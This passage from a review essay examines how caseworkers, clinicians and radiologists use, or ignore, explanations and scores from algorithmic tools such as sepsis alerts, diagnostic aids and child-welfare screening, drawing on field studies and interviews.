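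A woman's claim scores 76. Holding it takes the caseworker one minute, because the software drafts the letter. Paying it would take about 20 minutes, for a call to the employer and a careful note, and she could settle two and a half other claims in that time. The woman will wait three weeks for her money, but the caseworker's figures do not include that delay. The theory predicts that the caseworker will send the letter without opening the panel. The top factor in the panel is an undeclared second employer, but the woman has only one employer, which changed its name in March. The caseworker would probably have noticed this if she had looked.

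A week later the claimant phones to ask where her money is. Now the caseworker opens the explanation panel to help her answer and end the call. She reads out the two employers' names, and the claimant says they are the same firm. They find the error through the explanation, but only because the claimant phoned.

Another claim with a score of 76 comes from a man who told the caseworker last month that his second job was ending, which the model doesn't know. She wants to pay him, so she opens the panel, sees that the second job raised his score, and writes in the override box that it has ended. Because she knows which point to answer, the override takes her ten minutes instead of 20. Her discretion has corrected the tool in this case, but a third claimant, who also lost a second job and never got through on the phone, receives the standard letter. Two people in the same situation have been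 treated differently because one of them reached a sympathetic official.

After a critical audit, managers add a box that caseworkers must tick to confirm that they have reviewed the factors behind each score. If reading a panel takes a minute, 45 panels would take up an eighth of the caseworker's six hours, and her caseload has not been reduced. She ticks the box without opening most of the panels, and the office records every explanation as reviewed. If each letter had to state the main factor, she would need to open the panel to find it, but she could still copy it out without asking whether it was true.

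### Where the theory may not apply

Lipsky ties his analysis to particular working conditions: too few resources, demand that grows with supply, unclear goals, performance that is hard to measure, and clients who mostly cannot go elsewhere. He says a legal services lawyer with only four or five cases at a time would behave differently. Bovens and Zouridis write more narrowly about large agencies that make routine decisions under detailed laws, and leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing will change in the same way.

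Physicians fit the theory only in part. Many are short of time, and the Veterans Administration doctors are among Lipsky's best examples. But physicians have more professional standing and less supervision than benefits clerks. They may also see the harm from a wrong decision within hours and have to answer for it personally. Checking a doubtful output can protect the physician as well as the patient, so the same reasoning would predict that physicians check more. They may do it by examining the patient, though, rather than by reading the explanation.

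Company staff are less like the public workers Lipsky studied. Customers can often go elsewhere, and managers can count sales or unpaid loans more easily than schools can measure good teaching. A salesperson on commission loses money by chasing bad leads, so she has her own reason to find out whether a score is any good. A recruiter sorting hundreds of applications may be more like a caseworker, since rejected applicants have little power over her and she may never learn that she turned down a good one.

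The theory is also hard to refute, because researchers can interpret almost any behaviour as coping once they have observed it. They can explain following a score as avoiding blame and ignoring it as defending discretion. To test the theory, a researcher has to specify in advance which pressures apply in a given office and predict how staff will respond.

Others dispute that frontline workers still have much discretion. *Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management* describes some commentators' view that managers have removed it through procedures, budgets and surveillance, but considers Lipsky's analysis robust against that view. Bovens and Zouridis expect discretion to move to designers. If either account is right, explanations shown to frontline staff will make little difference, because those staff no longer make the real decisions. Explanations would be more useful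 to designers, auditors and the officials who hear appeals.

Supporting this rival prediction requires comparing how much discretion caseworkers have under a new tool with how much they had under the old rules. *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?* points out that social service agencies limit frontline staff's discretion even without algorithms.

Both predictions can also hold in the same office. In the invented case, managers determined which claimants would face a delay by setting the threshold at 70, but the caseworker still decided which of them to spare. Some evidence suggests that tools do not simply remove discretion. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), a two-year ethnography of one agency, found that problems with its algorithms gave caseworkers extra repair work and led to inconsistent decisions at street level.

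## Clinical alerts and advice under time pressure

Street-level bureaucracy theory predicts that busy workers will read an explanation when it saves them time or protects them from blame. Hospital staff who receive sepsis alerts are short of time and may be blamed for a missed case. Sepsis can damage organs within hours, and its early signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, are also common in patients who don't have it.

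### How an alert reaches a clinician

Older sepsis alerts apply a fixed rule, such as two signs of inflammation plus one sign of a failing organ. Newer ones calculate a risk from many measurements and update it as results come in. Sepsis Watch, which Duke University Hospital in North Carolina launched in its emergency department in November 2018, does both. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) reports that the software pulls data from the electronic record every five minutes and picks out patients who already meet the hospital's criteria for sepsis. Once an hour, a neural network estimates each remaining patient's chance of meeting them within the next four hours.

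Each patient appears on a tablet as a coloured card, which is black if the patient meets the criteria and red if the patient is at high risk. A rapid response nurse, who also helps with deteriorating patients elsewhere in the hospital, carries the tablet. When a black or red card appears, she reads the patient's chart and phones the emergency physician in charge. If the physician agrees that the patient probably has sepsis, the nurse checks that staff take blood cultures, measure lactate (a sign of poor circulation) and give antibiotics within three hours. Before the launch, 51% of the department's sepsis patients got all three in time.

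Delays can use up much of the warning time. A worrying result may wait almost an hour for the next risk update. The nurse then has to read the chart, and the physician may be resuscitating someone else. One Duke nurse said she sometimes waited an hour or two to get through. The physician then has a few minutes to read any explanation and decide whether to see the patient, order treatment or wait.

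### TREWS and its stars

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, or TREWS, sends its sepsis alerts straight to the treating staff through the electronic record. A physician opens the TREWS page and confirms that the patient has sepsis, dismisses the alert, or pauses it until more information is available. The page also lists the measurements in the model, with a star beside the most important ones.

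The system chooses which of the patient's values to star by replacing each in turn with the population average and calculating how much the risk changes. Suppose a patient's risk is 0.60. It would be 0.35 with an average lactate and 0.57 with an average temperature, so lactate would get a star before temperature. Clinicians see the star but not the size of the change. Since the ranking uses only the size of the change, not its direction, a star could mark a value that lowered the risk.

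Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months at a 285-bed community hospital in the north-eastern United States. Competing demands on their time limited how far they could explore features such as the stars. Henry and colleagues don't say how many clinicians this affected or how often. The stars were on the page where physicians entered their response, so physicians didn't have to open a separate panel to see them. But we can't tell from the interviews whether a physician glanced at the stars and moved on or never noticed them.

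Most of the clinicians could not say how TREWS differed from the hospital's previous, rule-based alert, except that TREWS used more measurements. Some wrongly believed it also checked values against fixed thresholds. They used TREWS despite their poor mental models of it, and did not think knowing its reasoning in a particular case would change their decision. One physician thought it was enough to know that TREWS was a machine learning tool that did data mining.

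Staff trusted TREWS because they had watched how it behaved with different kinds of patient, and because colleagues or department heads had recommended it. Some relied on validation studies, and one emergency physician wanted to know whether the patients in those studies resembled his or her own. Staff could also question the developers and ask for changes. Most of this happened away from the patient, when they had time to evaluate the tool.

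Physicians wanted to check an alert by examining the patient. TREWS made this easier because its developers, after feedback from clinicians, had delayed each alert until there was some sign of organ dysfunction for a physician to find. The clinicians were more doubtful about alerts that come before any symptoms. When asked what would persuade them to act on one, they suggested evidence from clinical trials, or the experience of dismissing an alert and later learning that the patient did have sepsis. So the stars may have mattered little partly because the developers had accepted less early warning in order to give physicians alerts they could verify.

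### What 31,591 alerts show

Henry and colleagues also cite two years of log data from five hospitals that used TREWS, including the one where they did the interviews. The system issued 31,591 alerts, and clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them. The counts below are approximate because the published percentages are rounded.

| When clinicians responded | Share of all alerts | Number of alerts |
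|---|---|---|
| Within one hour | 53% | 16,700 |
| Between one and three hours | 20% | 6,300 |
| After three hours | 16% | 5,100 |
| No evaluation entered | 11% | 3,500 |

Clinicians evaluated about 28,100 alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of them, or roughly 10,700. They left only 3,500 alerts without a recorded response. Counting every unconfirmed alert as ignored would give 20,900, or 66% of all alerts, because it would include about 17,400 that clinicians had evaluated.

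A physician has used an alert even if they dismiss it after examining the patient and deciding that dehydration explains the readings. Any sepsis alert will flag some patients who don't have sepsis, because a threshold high enough to exclude them all would miss many who do. TREWS caught 82% of cases. Rules similar to the hospital's old one had a higher proportion of false alarms at other hospitals, where fewer than 20% of flagged patients had sepsis. High override rates for drug alerts should also be interpreted with caution, since some of those alerts are right to override.

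An evaluation doesn't prove that anyone thought about the alert. For *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition*, Silvestri, Kmiec and colleagues (2022) interviewed hospital staff in Pennsylvania. One described repeatedly clicking away a sepsis alert other than TREWS "just to get it off the screen". A log could record that click as a response. Conversely, for some of the 3,500 TREWS alerts without an evaluation, staff may have treated the patient promptly but not filled in the form. The published figures also don't show whether anyone used the stars.

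### The nurse on the phone at Duke

Sepsis Watch showed no explanation with its alerts. Sendak and colleagues write that Duke's clinical leaders were willing to give up interpretability for a higher share of correct alerts, because sepsis has many causes and the treatment is largely the same for all of them. This is a good reason for a physician not to need the cause after accepting that the patient has sepsis, but it doesn't help a physician who doubts the alert.

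For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed seven emergency physicians and eight rapid response nurses in early 2019. One nurse said physicians would ask her why a patient who didn't look septic had come up as high risk. She couldn't tell them, because she knew only which colour the model had assigned.

The nurse could tell physicians what was in the chart. Another nurse described a typical call, in which she would mention the patient's cough, note that the physician had already ordered a lactate test and antibiotics, and ask whether the physician suspected sepsis. She included these details partly to show that she had prepared. The physician's reasons to worry therefore came from the nurse's reading of the chart, which might not match the basis for the model's output. They could help the physician decide what to do for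 the patient, but they didn't show whether the model was wrong.

One physician worked out a likely reason for the calls from Sepsis Watch, which seemed to come an hour after they ordered blood cultures. This fits the design, because the system updates the risk hourly and its developers deliberately included signs of clinicians' suspicion, such as lactate tests or antibiotics, to make the predictions more accurate. But these inputs can also make an alert less informative, since it may reflect only what the physician already suspects. An explanation that listed recent orders as the main factor would have let the physician see this at once, and might have let the nurse skip the call.

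The calls were a burden. On an average day, about 14 patients met the sepsis criteria and seven more were at high risk, so there was nearly one patient to discuss every hour. Nurses learned to group patients from the same part of the department into one call, avoid calling during shift changes, and ask whether it was a good time. Physicians still found the calls disruptive, especially when they learned nothing new, but preferred them to pop-ups, which they said they were more likely to ignore.

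One nurse said physicians at first asked whether the calls had something to do with lawsuits. They worried about being sued for malpractice if they declined to treat a patient who then developed sepsis. Madeleine Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone describes this position well. Elish also studied Sepsis Watch, and an early paper (Elish, 2018) drew on about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation at Duke. In a later report, *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins argue that the tool disrupted working relationships and that the nurses did most of the work of repairing them. Much of this work was hidden and undervalued. It included managing the difference in rank between a nurse with a tablet and a physician who had not asked for her advice.

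If Elish and Watkins are right, Duke could use an unexplained score partly because it had nurses to interpret it. A researcher who looked only at the tablet would record that there was no explanation and miss the conversation in which physicians asked for one. But some nurses felt uncomfortable judging a patient on so little information and waited for more to appear in the chart before they called, which used up part of the model's early warning.

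Physicians trusted Sepsis Watch less than the nurses did, and mentioned patients it had missed or wrongly flagged. A later test of the model at four other emergency departments shows that a model can rank patients well and still produce many false alarms. Singla, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, report that it scored between 0.91 and 0.96 for ranking patients by risk, where 1 is perfect. But the share of flagged patients who had sepsis, roughly averaged across all possible thresholds, was only 0.18 to 0.25. Sepsis is uncommon, so even a small error rate among patients without it leads to many false alarms.

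Several physicians told Sandhu and colleagues that they would trust the model more if someone showed them cases it had caught and they had missed. Sendak and colleagues found that statistics mattered to hospital leaders while individual patients mattered to frontline staff, and Duke began preparing reports on individual cases. TREWS users made a similar point about learning from experience. Staff at both hospitals seem to have wanted evidence that the tool was right about patients like theirs more than an explanation of how it reached a particular score.

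### Would less satisfied users want explanations?

This evidence may understate the need for explanation because it comes from places where the tools were doing fairly well, and people who are happy with a tool have less reason to ask how it works. Everyone Henry and colleagues interviewed had used TREWS for at least six months. The interviewers belonged to the research team, and the authors' affiliations include a company, Bayesian Health. Staff who disliked the system may have been less likely to volunteer for an interview, or more polite if they did.

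Henry and colleagues warn that such a warm reception may not be typical, and describe their conclusions as provisional theories from a small number of interviews at one hospital. Sandhu and colleagues point out that four of their 15 interviewees had helped to develop Sepsis Watch, which could have made the findings more positive. The clinicians who said an explanation wouldn't change their decisions were also guessing about their own behaviour, much like the Australian clinicians who expected to need explanations less with experience.

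Silvestri and colleagues' findings are closer to what the objection predicts. They interviewed 15 people in a hospital system that had tried two versions of a sepsis alert, which staff remembered as too frequent and often wrong. Asked about a future alert, clinicians wanted supporting information such as trends in vital signs. Some said they would rather trust their own judgement than an alert without a clear explanation.

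But the future alert was hypothetical, and people asked what a display should contain will usually think of something to add. Supporting information was not enough to make the existing alert worth reading for the clinician who kept clicking it away. That clinician said the alert did show vital signs, but was already confident in the treatment plan and busy with something else.

Staff may well want explanations more when a tool has a poor record, but none of these interview studies could show whether explanations would help staff catch the tool's mistakes.

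### A diagnosis aid in rural Chinese clinics

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *"Brilliant AI Doctor" in Rural China*, studied a tool that suited its users much less. They had no connection with the developer or the government agency that introduced the system. After reading about it in the news, they contacted all 18 local clinics in Pinggu, a rural district of Beijing, and six let them in. In the summer of 2019, about six months after the system arrived, they spent ten days observing in the clinics and interviewed 22 clinicians.

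Brilliant Doctor is a tool that suggests diagnoses, tests and treatments. Clinicians can use it by clicking through about 50 questions, which takes at least ten minutes. The clinicians said a doctor typically saw 75 patients a day. Spending ten minutes on the questions for each patient would take twelve and a half hours. Actual visits lasted two to four minutes, and other patients waited in the same room and interrupted. Clinicians rarely used the questions, although the designers had meant them to make the work easier.

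The other way to use the system requires no extra questions. As the clinician types notes, it updates a short list of possible diagnoses, each with a percentage. By default, it also gives a simple explanation by highlighting in blue the symptoms behind the suggestions. But the window covered a third of the screen and sometimes hid the "Save" button. Clinicians minimised it because they needed to save the record, not because they objected to the explanation.

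There was also little to explain in most visits, because about 80% of patients came for a repeat prescription or needed a referral to a hospital, and the clinician already knew what to do. The system recommended scans that the clinics couldn't perform and drugs they didn't stock. Regulations barred the clinicians from recording some diagnoses, so one who suspected hypertension could write only that the patient had high blood pressure and needed further examination.

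Clinicians wanted reasons for the drug warnings, but the system marked some drugs "proceed with caution" and others "critically forbidden" without enough information to show why. Clinicians had to work out for themselves how serious the problem was. When many warnings built up in a scrolling box, clinicians did not read them at all.

The system could also retrieve similar cases from leading hospitals. Some clinicians didn't know this feature existed, and most reported very little training. One who knew about it used it for unusual patients, and also to learn when nobody was waiting. During a two-minute visit, the similar cases would have been a distraction.

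Nearly everyone interviewed was still positive about the system. Many said they frequently compared their own diagnosis with its suggestions and looked into any disagreement. But they also said they rarely used it, so they may have been thinking of the minority of visits with an unfamiliar illness. The clinic presidents had helped recruit them, which could also have encouraged praise. Their praise shows that they saw some use for a second opinion, but it is weak evidence of how often they read one.

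### Unheeded warnings in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, had a similar problem. In 2024 it gave clinicians a button that sent their notes to a language model for comments. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often did nothing about comments that were correct. In January 2025, Penda replaced it with a version that runs automatically. Whenever a clinician finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the new version, AI Consult, checks it and returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red brings up a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

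In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report a study of almost 40,000 visits to 15 clinics over eleven weeks. Penda gave this version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians. For the other half, the software made the same checks but stored the results without showing them, so the researchers could see what clinicians would have done without the warnings.

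Penda tracked how many visits were "left in red", meaning the last check of some part of the record was still red. Suppose a clinician prescribes an antibiotic for a viral cold and gets a red warning. If she deletes the prescription, the software checks again and will probably return green, but if she acknowledges the warning and keeps the antibiotic, the visit is left in red.

At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended in red in both groups. Clinicians who saw the warnings left the same kinds of problem in the record about as often as those who didn't. The software showed them a reason and made them acknowledge it, but this had little effect on what they did.

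Penda's managers considered that clinicians might not be seeing the warnings in time, might not be reading them, or might disagree with them. They went to every clinic to watch. The software had slowed down because so many people were using it, so warnings arrived too late. Engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so coaches asked them to write the notes first. This mattered because, in earlier testing, clinicians had found it awkward to take back a plan they had just explained to a patient.

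Penda also chose a respected clinician at each clinic to coach the others, and held sessions on real cases in which someone had acted on a red warning. It sent each clinician their own left-in-red rate and showed how it compared with their colleagues'. Many were surprised by where they stood. The rate then fell to about 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other group.

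Independent physicians rated a sample of the records without knowing which group each visit belonged to. In the main period, after the first month, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. In the first month the reductions had been 6% and 4%, small enough to be due to chance. The tool gave reasons in both periods, so reasons alone can't account for the improvement. Penda changed the speed, the coaching, the social pressure and the instructions to the model at around the same time, so the study can't show which change mattered most.

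The raters judged written records, which clinicians can improve without improving care. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool and 4.3% of the others were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. Every clinician with the tool got reasons along with the warnings, so the study didn't test whether warnings alone would have worked as well.

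When the last treatment warning was still red, the physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits. When the last diagnosis warning was still red, they found a diagnostic error in 46%. So clinicians may have been right to keep their decision in many of the visits left in red. By the end, some of the clinicians with the lowest rates of such visits had reached zero. They may have read every reason and agreed with it, or they may have learned that changing the record was quicker than defending it. Among clinicians with the highest rates, the improvement had partly reversed, and Korom and colleagues suspect that they had stopped engaging with the tool.

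## Radiology and clinical meetings observed

While research on the sepsis tools relied mostly on interviews with staff, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, mainly watched radiologists work. Starting in January 2019, they spent more than 500 hours over ten months in a large US teaching hospital they call Urbanside. They observed 40 radiologists and more than 1,000 diagnoses, and held 33 interviews. The radiologists were also training students, so they often explained their reasoning aloud, including doubts that a usage log would not record.

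### Three tools in one hospital

Urbanside's chest department used a tool to detect lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer. The breast department used one to detect signs of cancer on mammograms. The paediatric department used one to estimate bone age, a measure of how mature a child's skeleton is. Bone age helps doctors decide whether to prescribe growth hormone. In all three departments, radiologists formed their own opinion before they looked at the tool's result.

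| | Lung nodules | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tool displayed | A circle on the CT scan | A star for a mass, a triangle for calcium deposits or a plus sign for both | An age in years and months, and "normal" or "abnormal", already entered in the report |
| What radiologists could check it against | Thin slices through the chest at adjustable contrast, and earlier scans | Eight views of the breasts, earlier mammograms and sometimes ultrasound | One X-ray of the hand and a textbook of standard images |
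| What they usually did when they disagreed | Examined the marked area and regularly revised their diagnosis | Glanced at the marked area and dismissed it | Looked at the X-ray again and kept their own estimate |

None of the tools gave reasons for their output. The software circled possible nodules but did not show what made those spots different from the tissue around them. Developers could produce heatmaps showing which parts of the hand mattered most to the bone-age algorithm, but the version at Urbanside did not include them.

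### When the tool and the radiologist disagreed

In each department, the tool's result differed from the radiologist's first opinion in most of the cases that Lebovitz and colleagues observed. The two cancer tools sometimes failed to mark something the radiologist had found, but more often they marked something extra.

A chest radiologist who saw an unexpected circle would zoom in on it and scroll through the neighbouring slices, because a blood vessel continues from one slice to the next while a nodule ends abruptly. The radiologist would also adjust the contrast to judge how dense the spot was, and open earlier scans to see whether it had grown. One radiologist found three marks on areas he had not flagged. He checked each one, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Another recognised his two unexpected marks as normal bone.

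Lebovitz and colleagues call these steps AI interrogation practices, meaning the ways experts relate their own claims to the AI's. The name is slightly misleading because the tool could not answer questions, and the radiologists examined the scan instead.

Breast radiologists looked briefly at the software's extra marks and dismissed most of them as false alarms, such as scars or calcium deposits they already knew to be harmless. The absence of a mark didn't reassure them either. One said that if an area worried you, you couldn't decide against a biopsy just because the software had called it normal. A radiologist who did that would have had little defence if the patient turned out to have cancer.

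In the paediatric department, one radiologist judged a boy's bone age to be between eight and nine, then saw that the tool's estimate was close to ten. She said she would try to find out why, but she could only recheck the same X-ray and textbook, and after doing so she kept her own estimate. Lebovitz and colleagues don't count this as interrogation because she had no new way to examine the result. But she was willing to investigate, so attitude alone doesn't explain the difference between departments.

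The chest radiologists' checks took extra time, but Lebovitz and colleagues do not report how much. In the breast department, each radiologist evaluated over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each. One more minute per patient would have added about an hour and 40 minutes to the day.

### Why the chest department engaged

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons why some radiologists interrogate a tool and others don't: whether it reduces their uncertainty, how much time they have, and how much their other equipment lets them check.

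Chest radiologists worried most about overlooking a nodule, and they believed the tool caught some that they missed. When the tool failed to load one afternoon, a radiologist messaged the technician, then phoned, and worked on another case while she waited. She reluctantly finished the report without it. Her behaviour is better evidence that she valued the tool than praise in an interview would be.

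Breast radiologists also feared missing something, but they found it harder to decide whether an abnormality was malignant. Each triangle the AI tool placed on an image gave them another area to judge, and after years of false alarms, they expected little from these marks. Radiologists who assessed bone age had considered the task simple before they had an AI tool for it, and the tool mostly made them less sure of their answers.

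Three departments are too few to tell which of these differences mattered most. The chest department had richer images and a tool that was more welcome than the paediatric department's, and it probably had more time per case than the breast department. Giving breast radiologists more time might not have changed much if they still expected most marks to be wrong.

The bone-age radiologists are the clearest example so far of people who wanted an explanation so they could judge an output. Two of them wondered whether the tool was using the wrist bones, which they considered less reliable than the fingers. One said they might disagree with the tool if it was. A heatmap could have helped them find out. The TREWS users, by contrast, thought knowing the system's reasoning would not change their decisions, but they could examine the patient.

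Published results showed that all three tools performed well, but radiologists still struggled with outputs they could not understand. Lebovitz and colleagues therefore reject the view of a leader of AI research at Urbanside, who thought explanations were unnecessary if a tool performed well. They also think explanations would make engagement possible but not guarantee it, since someone has to find the time to read them. In the experiment on biased models, heatmaps did not help clinicians catch the models' errors, even when the clinicians had no other patients waiting.

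A radiologist can also engage with a tool and still be wrong. In one case, a breast radiologist had called a patient back because of an area that the tool had not marked. A colleague examined the new images and judged the area benign, consistent with the tool's output. But Urbanside lacked full information on patients' later outcomes, so Lebovitz and colleagues could not say whether dismissing the tool had led to better or worse care.

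### An earlier account of the same fieldwork

The contrast between departments is less clear in *Diagnostic Doubt and Artificial Intelligence* (Lebovitz, 2019), an earlier report on the Urbanside fieldwork that covers 34 radiologists and more than 500 diagnoses. In that report, chest and breast radiologists respond in much the same way. They briefly reconsider their opinion and rarely make a meaningful change to the diagnosis. In the 2022 article, chest radiologists regularly revise their diagnoses.

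Further observation may explain the change, since the later article covers about twice as many diagnoses. It also includes only licensed doctors and senior fellows, while the earlier report includes eight residents, who were still in training. Neither gives the share of chest cases in which the radiologist changed the diagnosis, which is needed to settle the matter. I have more trust in the finding that chest radiologists valued their tool than in the claim that it often changed their minds.

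The two accounts also differ on seniority. Lebovitz originally found that some senior radiologists used the cancer tools less consistently than their juniors, and one senior breast radiologist admitted skipping the marks when in a rush. The 2022 article reports that senior and junior radiologists used the tools similarly.

The earlier report has more detail on bone age. Radiologists changed the tool's figure in over 68% of cases, by anything from one month to two and a half years. A one-month correction is barely a disagreement, so the percentage overstates how often they thought the tool was wrong. An unchanged figure doesn't show that they fully agreed with it either, because the software had already entered it in the report. One radiologist accepted figures a couple of months away from his own, reasoning that the normal range was much wider than that.

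The tool also influenced people who did not defer to it, in a way that a count of overrides would not show. The textbook of standard images mostly uses whole years, and radiologists had traditionally reported ages that way. One radiologist now reported ages such as 13 years and 4 months from her own reading, and said she had been doing so since the AI started.

### How far the findings apply to newer tools

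The Urbanside tools are now several generations old. A newer mammography tool with fewer false alarms would leave breast radiologists fewer marks to examine and give them more reason to examine each one. It would not necessarily indicate whether an abnormality was malignant, or give a paediatric radiologist more than one X-ray to check.

McNamara and colleagues found that unexplained output was still common among the newer imaging products they reviewed. It is still uncertain whether radiologists would use explanations if they had them, because the recent reviews by Van Dort, Donoso-Guzmán and their colleagues contain little evidence from real use. For the same reason, the contrast at Urbanside can't be confirmed or overturned from these reviews.

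### Answering to colleagues

Radiologists also disagree with each other, but they can ask a colleague why. In *Holding AI to Account*, Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield (2022) argue that designers of explanations have given too little attention to such exchanges between colleagues. Most designs assume one user at one screen, but people in a hospital trust each other's judgements partly because any of them may have to explain a decision to someone else.

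When a radiologist asks a colleague about a shadow, the colleague fits the answer to what she already knows and can put it another way if she doesn't follow. Often she doesn't need to ask, because they share the same training and know what a competent reading looks like. A typical explanation display, such as a heatmap, changes from patient to patient, but it looks the same to a radiologist, a nurse and a surgeon, and none of them can ask a follow-up question.

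The radiologist must also answer for her own decision. If she acts on a tool's output, that output becomes part of the reason she gives to others. Procter and colleagues conclude that an explanation has to work for those people too. They want tools to offer several kinds of on-screen explanation, along with a searchable record of earlier cases that includes the tool's output, what staff decided and what turned out to be true.

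Their evidence comes from three of their earlier studies. In the UK breast screening programme, two radiologists read each mammogram. The first wrote down whether to recall the woman and added a brief comment, such as "new", which the second could understand because both did the same work. The form also recorded their reasons in case anyone questioned the decision later.

The second study followed meetings at a breast cancer clinic, where clinicians, radiologists, pathologists and nurses planned treatment together. The responsible clinician gave the patient's history, the radiologist showed the images, and the pathologist reported on the tissue samples. Others could ask about anything unclear or surprising. The people who supplied the evidence heard how it would be used and could object before the clinician wrote down a decision.

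The third study was the only one in which radiologists used AI. A prototype marked suspicious areas on mammograms but gave no reasons, so the radiologists had to come up with their own. One dismissed a mark as a flaw in the film because the software often marked the film's edge. Procter and colleagues call what users learn about a system's behaviour over time its biography, and warn that this knowledge may be partial and inaccurate because it rests on memory. The prototype never went into use, which they attribute partly to the fact that it could not explain its marks.

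The prototype also produced many false alarms, which could have been enough to make it fail. Procter and colleagues reply that even an accurate tool can do worse on some kinds of case, and that clinicians would still need reasons for their decisions. This is plausible, but the prototype had no explanations, so its failure cannot show whether explanations would have helped or whether the clinicians' colleagues would have found them adequate.

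Urbanside is a partial test of whether trust requires a tool that can explain its results, because the tools radiologists used there could not. A senior member of the department still called the chest radiologists' tool "mission-critical". Those radiologists could find evidence on the scan and use it to form their own reasons. A bone-age radiologist could not do this, and said that if someone asked how she knew a child's bone age was 11 years and 8 months, she wouldn't really know.

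I think Procter and colleagues are right that professionals need reasons they can give to others, but a tool does not always have to supply them. At Duke, too, physicians questioned the nurse who phoned about a sepsis alert, and she answered with evidence from the patient's chart. An explanation display matters most when the worker has no other evidence to offer.

### A prognosis in the corner of a slide

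*Unremarkable AI* (Yang, Steinfeld and Zimmerman, 2019) describes the design of a tool for meetings much like those at the breast cancer clinic. The teams in the study decide whether to implant a mechanical pump in patients with severe heart failure. Earlier fieldwork at three hospitals had shown why clinicians would probably not use an ordinary decision support tool. Physicians saw most patients as textbook cases and felt no need for a computer's help. They made decisions on ward rounds, in hallways and in meetings, while nurse practitioners and other staff did most of the computer work.

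Yang and colleagues therefore put the prediction where physicians would see it without looking for it. Their software was meant to fill in the meeting's slides from the patient's record, which staff otherwise did themselves. A small chart in the top right corner of the slide showed the patient's predicted survival after the implant and the most likely causes of death. They used "unremarkable" to mean that the tool should fit into the routine so well that people could ignore it most of the time.

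If the chart matched the physicians' view, the meeting could move on. If it didn't, everyone would see the conflict, and the senior physician might feel pressure to explain the decision. A junior doctor with doubts could point to the chart without claiming to know better than a superior. In this design, a prediction prompts people to explain themselves to each other, and the tool does not have to give a full explanation.

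Yang and colleagues could not test this on real decisions because no hospital would let them show predictions for current patients. Instead, physicians presented invented cases at meetings in two hospitals. The researchers also interviewed 17 clinicians from the heart-pump teams at three hospitals. They concluded that clinicians were more likely to encounter and accept a tool built into their routine. But no patient's treatment depended on the slides, so the evaluation cannot show whether a senior physician would slow down or a junior one speak up when making a real decision.

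In one hospital's meeting room, staff sat by rank along a 40-seat table. Most were too far away to read the screen, and only those near the front took part in the discussion. The junior staff whom the chart was supposed to encourage might not have been able to see it.

### Eye screening in Thailand

A tool may also fail before it produces an output for anyone to discuss. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that used a Google system to screen for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Before the system was introduced, nurses photographed patients' eyes, assessed the images and sent them to an ophthalmologist for review. Most felt comfortable judging whether the disease was present, but Beede and colleagues found that their ability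 varied.

The new system was supposed to shorten a wait of up to ten weeks to ten minutes. The technology site TechRecipe reported that, in practice, the system gave no diagnosis for more than a fifth of the images because it could not assess them, and that slow internet connections delayed the uploads.

Accuracy tests can miss the problem of unclear images. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared the algorithm with human graders on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, all clear enough to assess. That is a reasonable way to compare graders, but a nurse in a clinic also has to deal with photographs that aren't. When the system rejects an image, a heatmap of diseased areas would not help her. She might benefit more from a message saying that the left edge is blurred and she should retake the photograph.

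A larger study in the Thai programme, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, included 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. About 31.5% of the patients were referred, for reasons that included unreadable images and poor eyesight as well as retinal disease. As a safety measure, retina specialists also checked every image, so the result does not show how well nurses could have judged the system's output by themselves.

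## Child-welfare screening observed

Call screeners on child-abuse hotlines recommend whether the agency should investigate a family they will probably never meet. They rely on the caller's account, the family's records and perhaps a phone call to a relative or two. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, they also see a risk score. If they doubt the score, they can't examine the child themselves, whereas hospital staff who doubted an output could usually examine the patient or look at the scan again.

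### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services introduced the tool in 2016 for reports that state law lets the county dismiss without an investigation. The score runs from 1 to 20 and ranks reports by the estimated chance that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years. Developers built the first version using nearly 77,000 reports from 2010 to 2014 and could draw on 800 items of administrative data, such as earlier reports about the family. At first the tool also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The county dropped that prediction because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

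When a teacher phones about a pupil, for example, the call screener questions the teacher, looks up the people in the household, writes a report and runs the tool. The screener then recommends either screening the report in, which means the county investigates it, or screening it out. A supervisor reads the report, the recommendation and the score, and makes the final decision. If the supervisor screens the report in, it goes to a caseworker, who never sees the score. The county argues that the score therefore cannot affect the investigation's findings.

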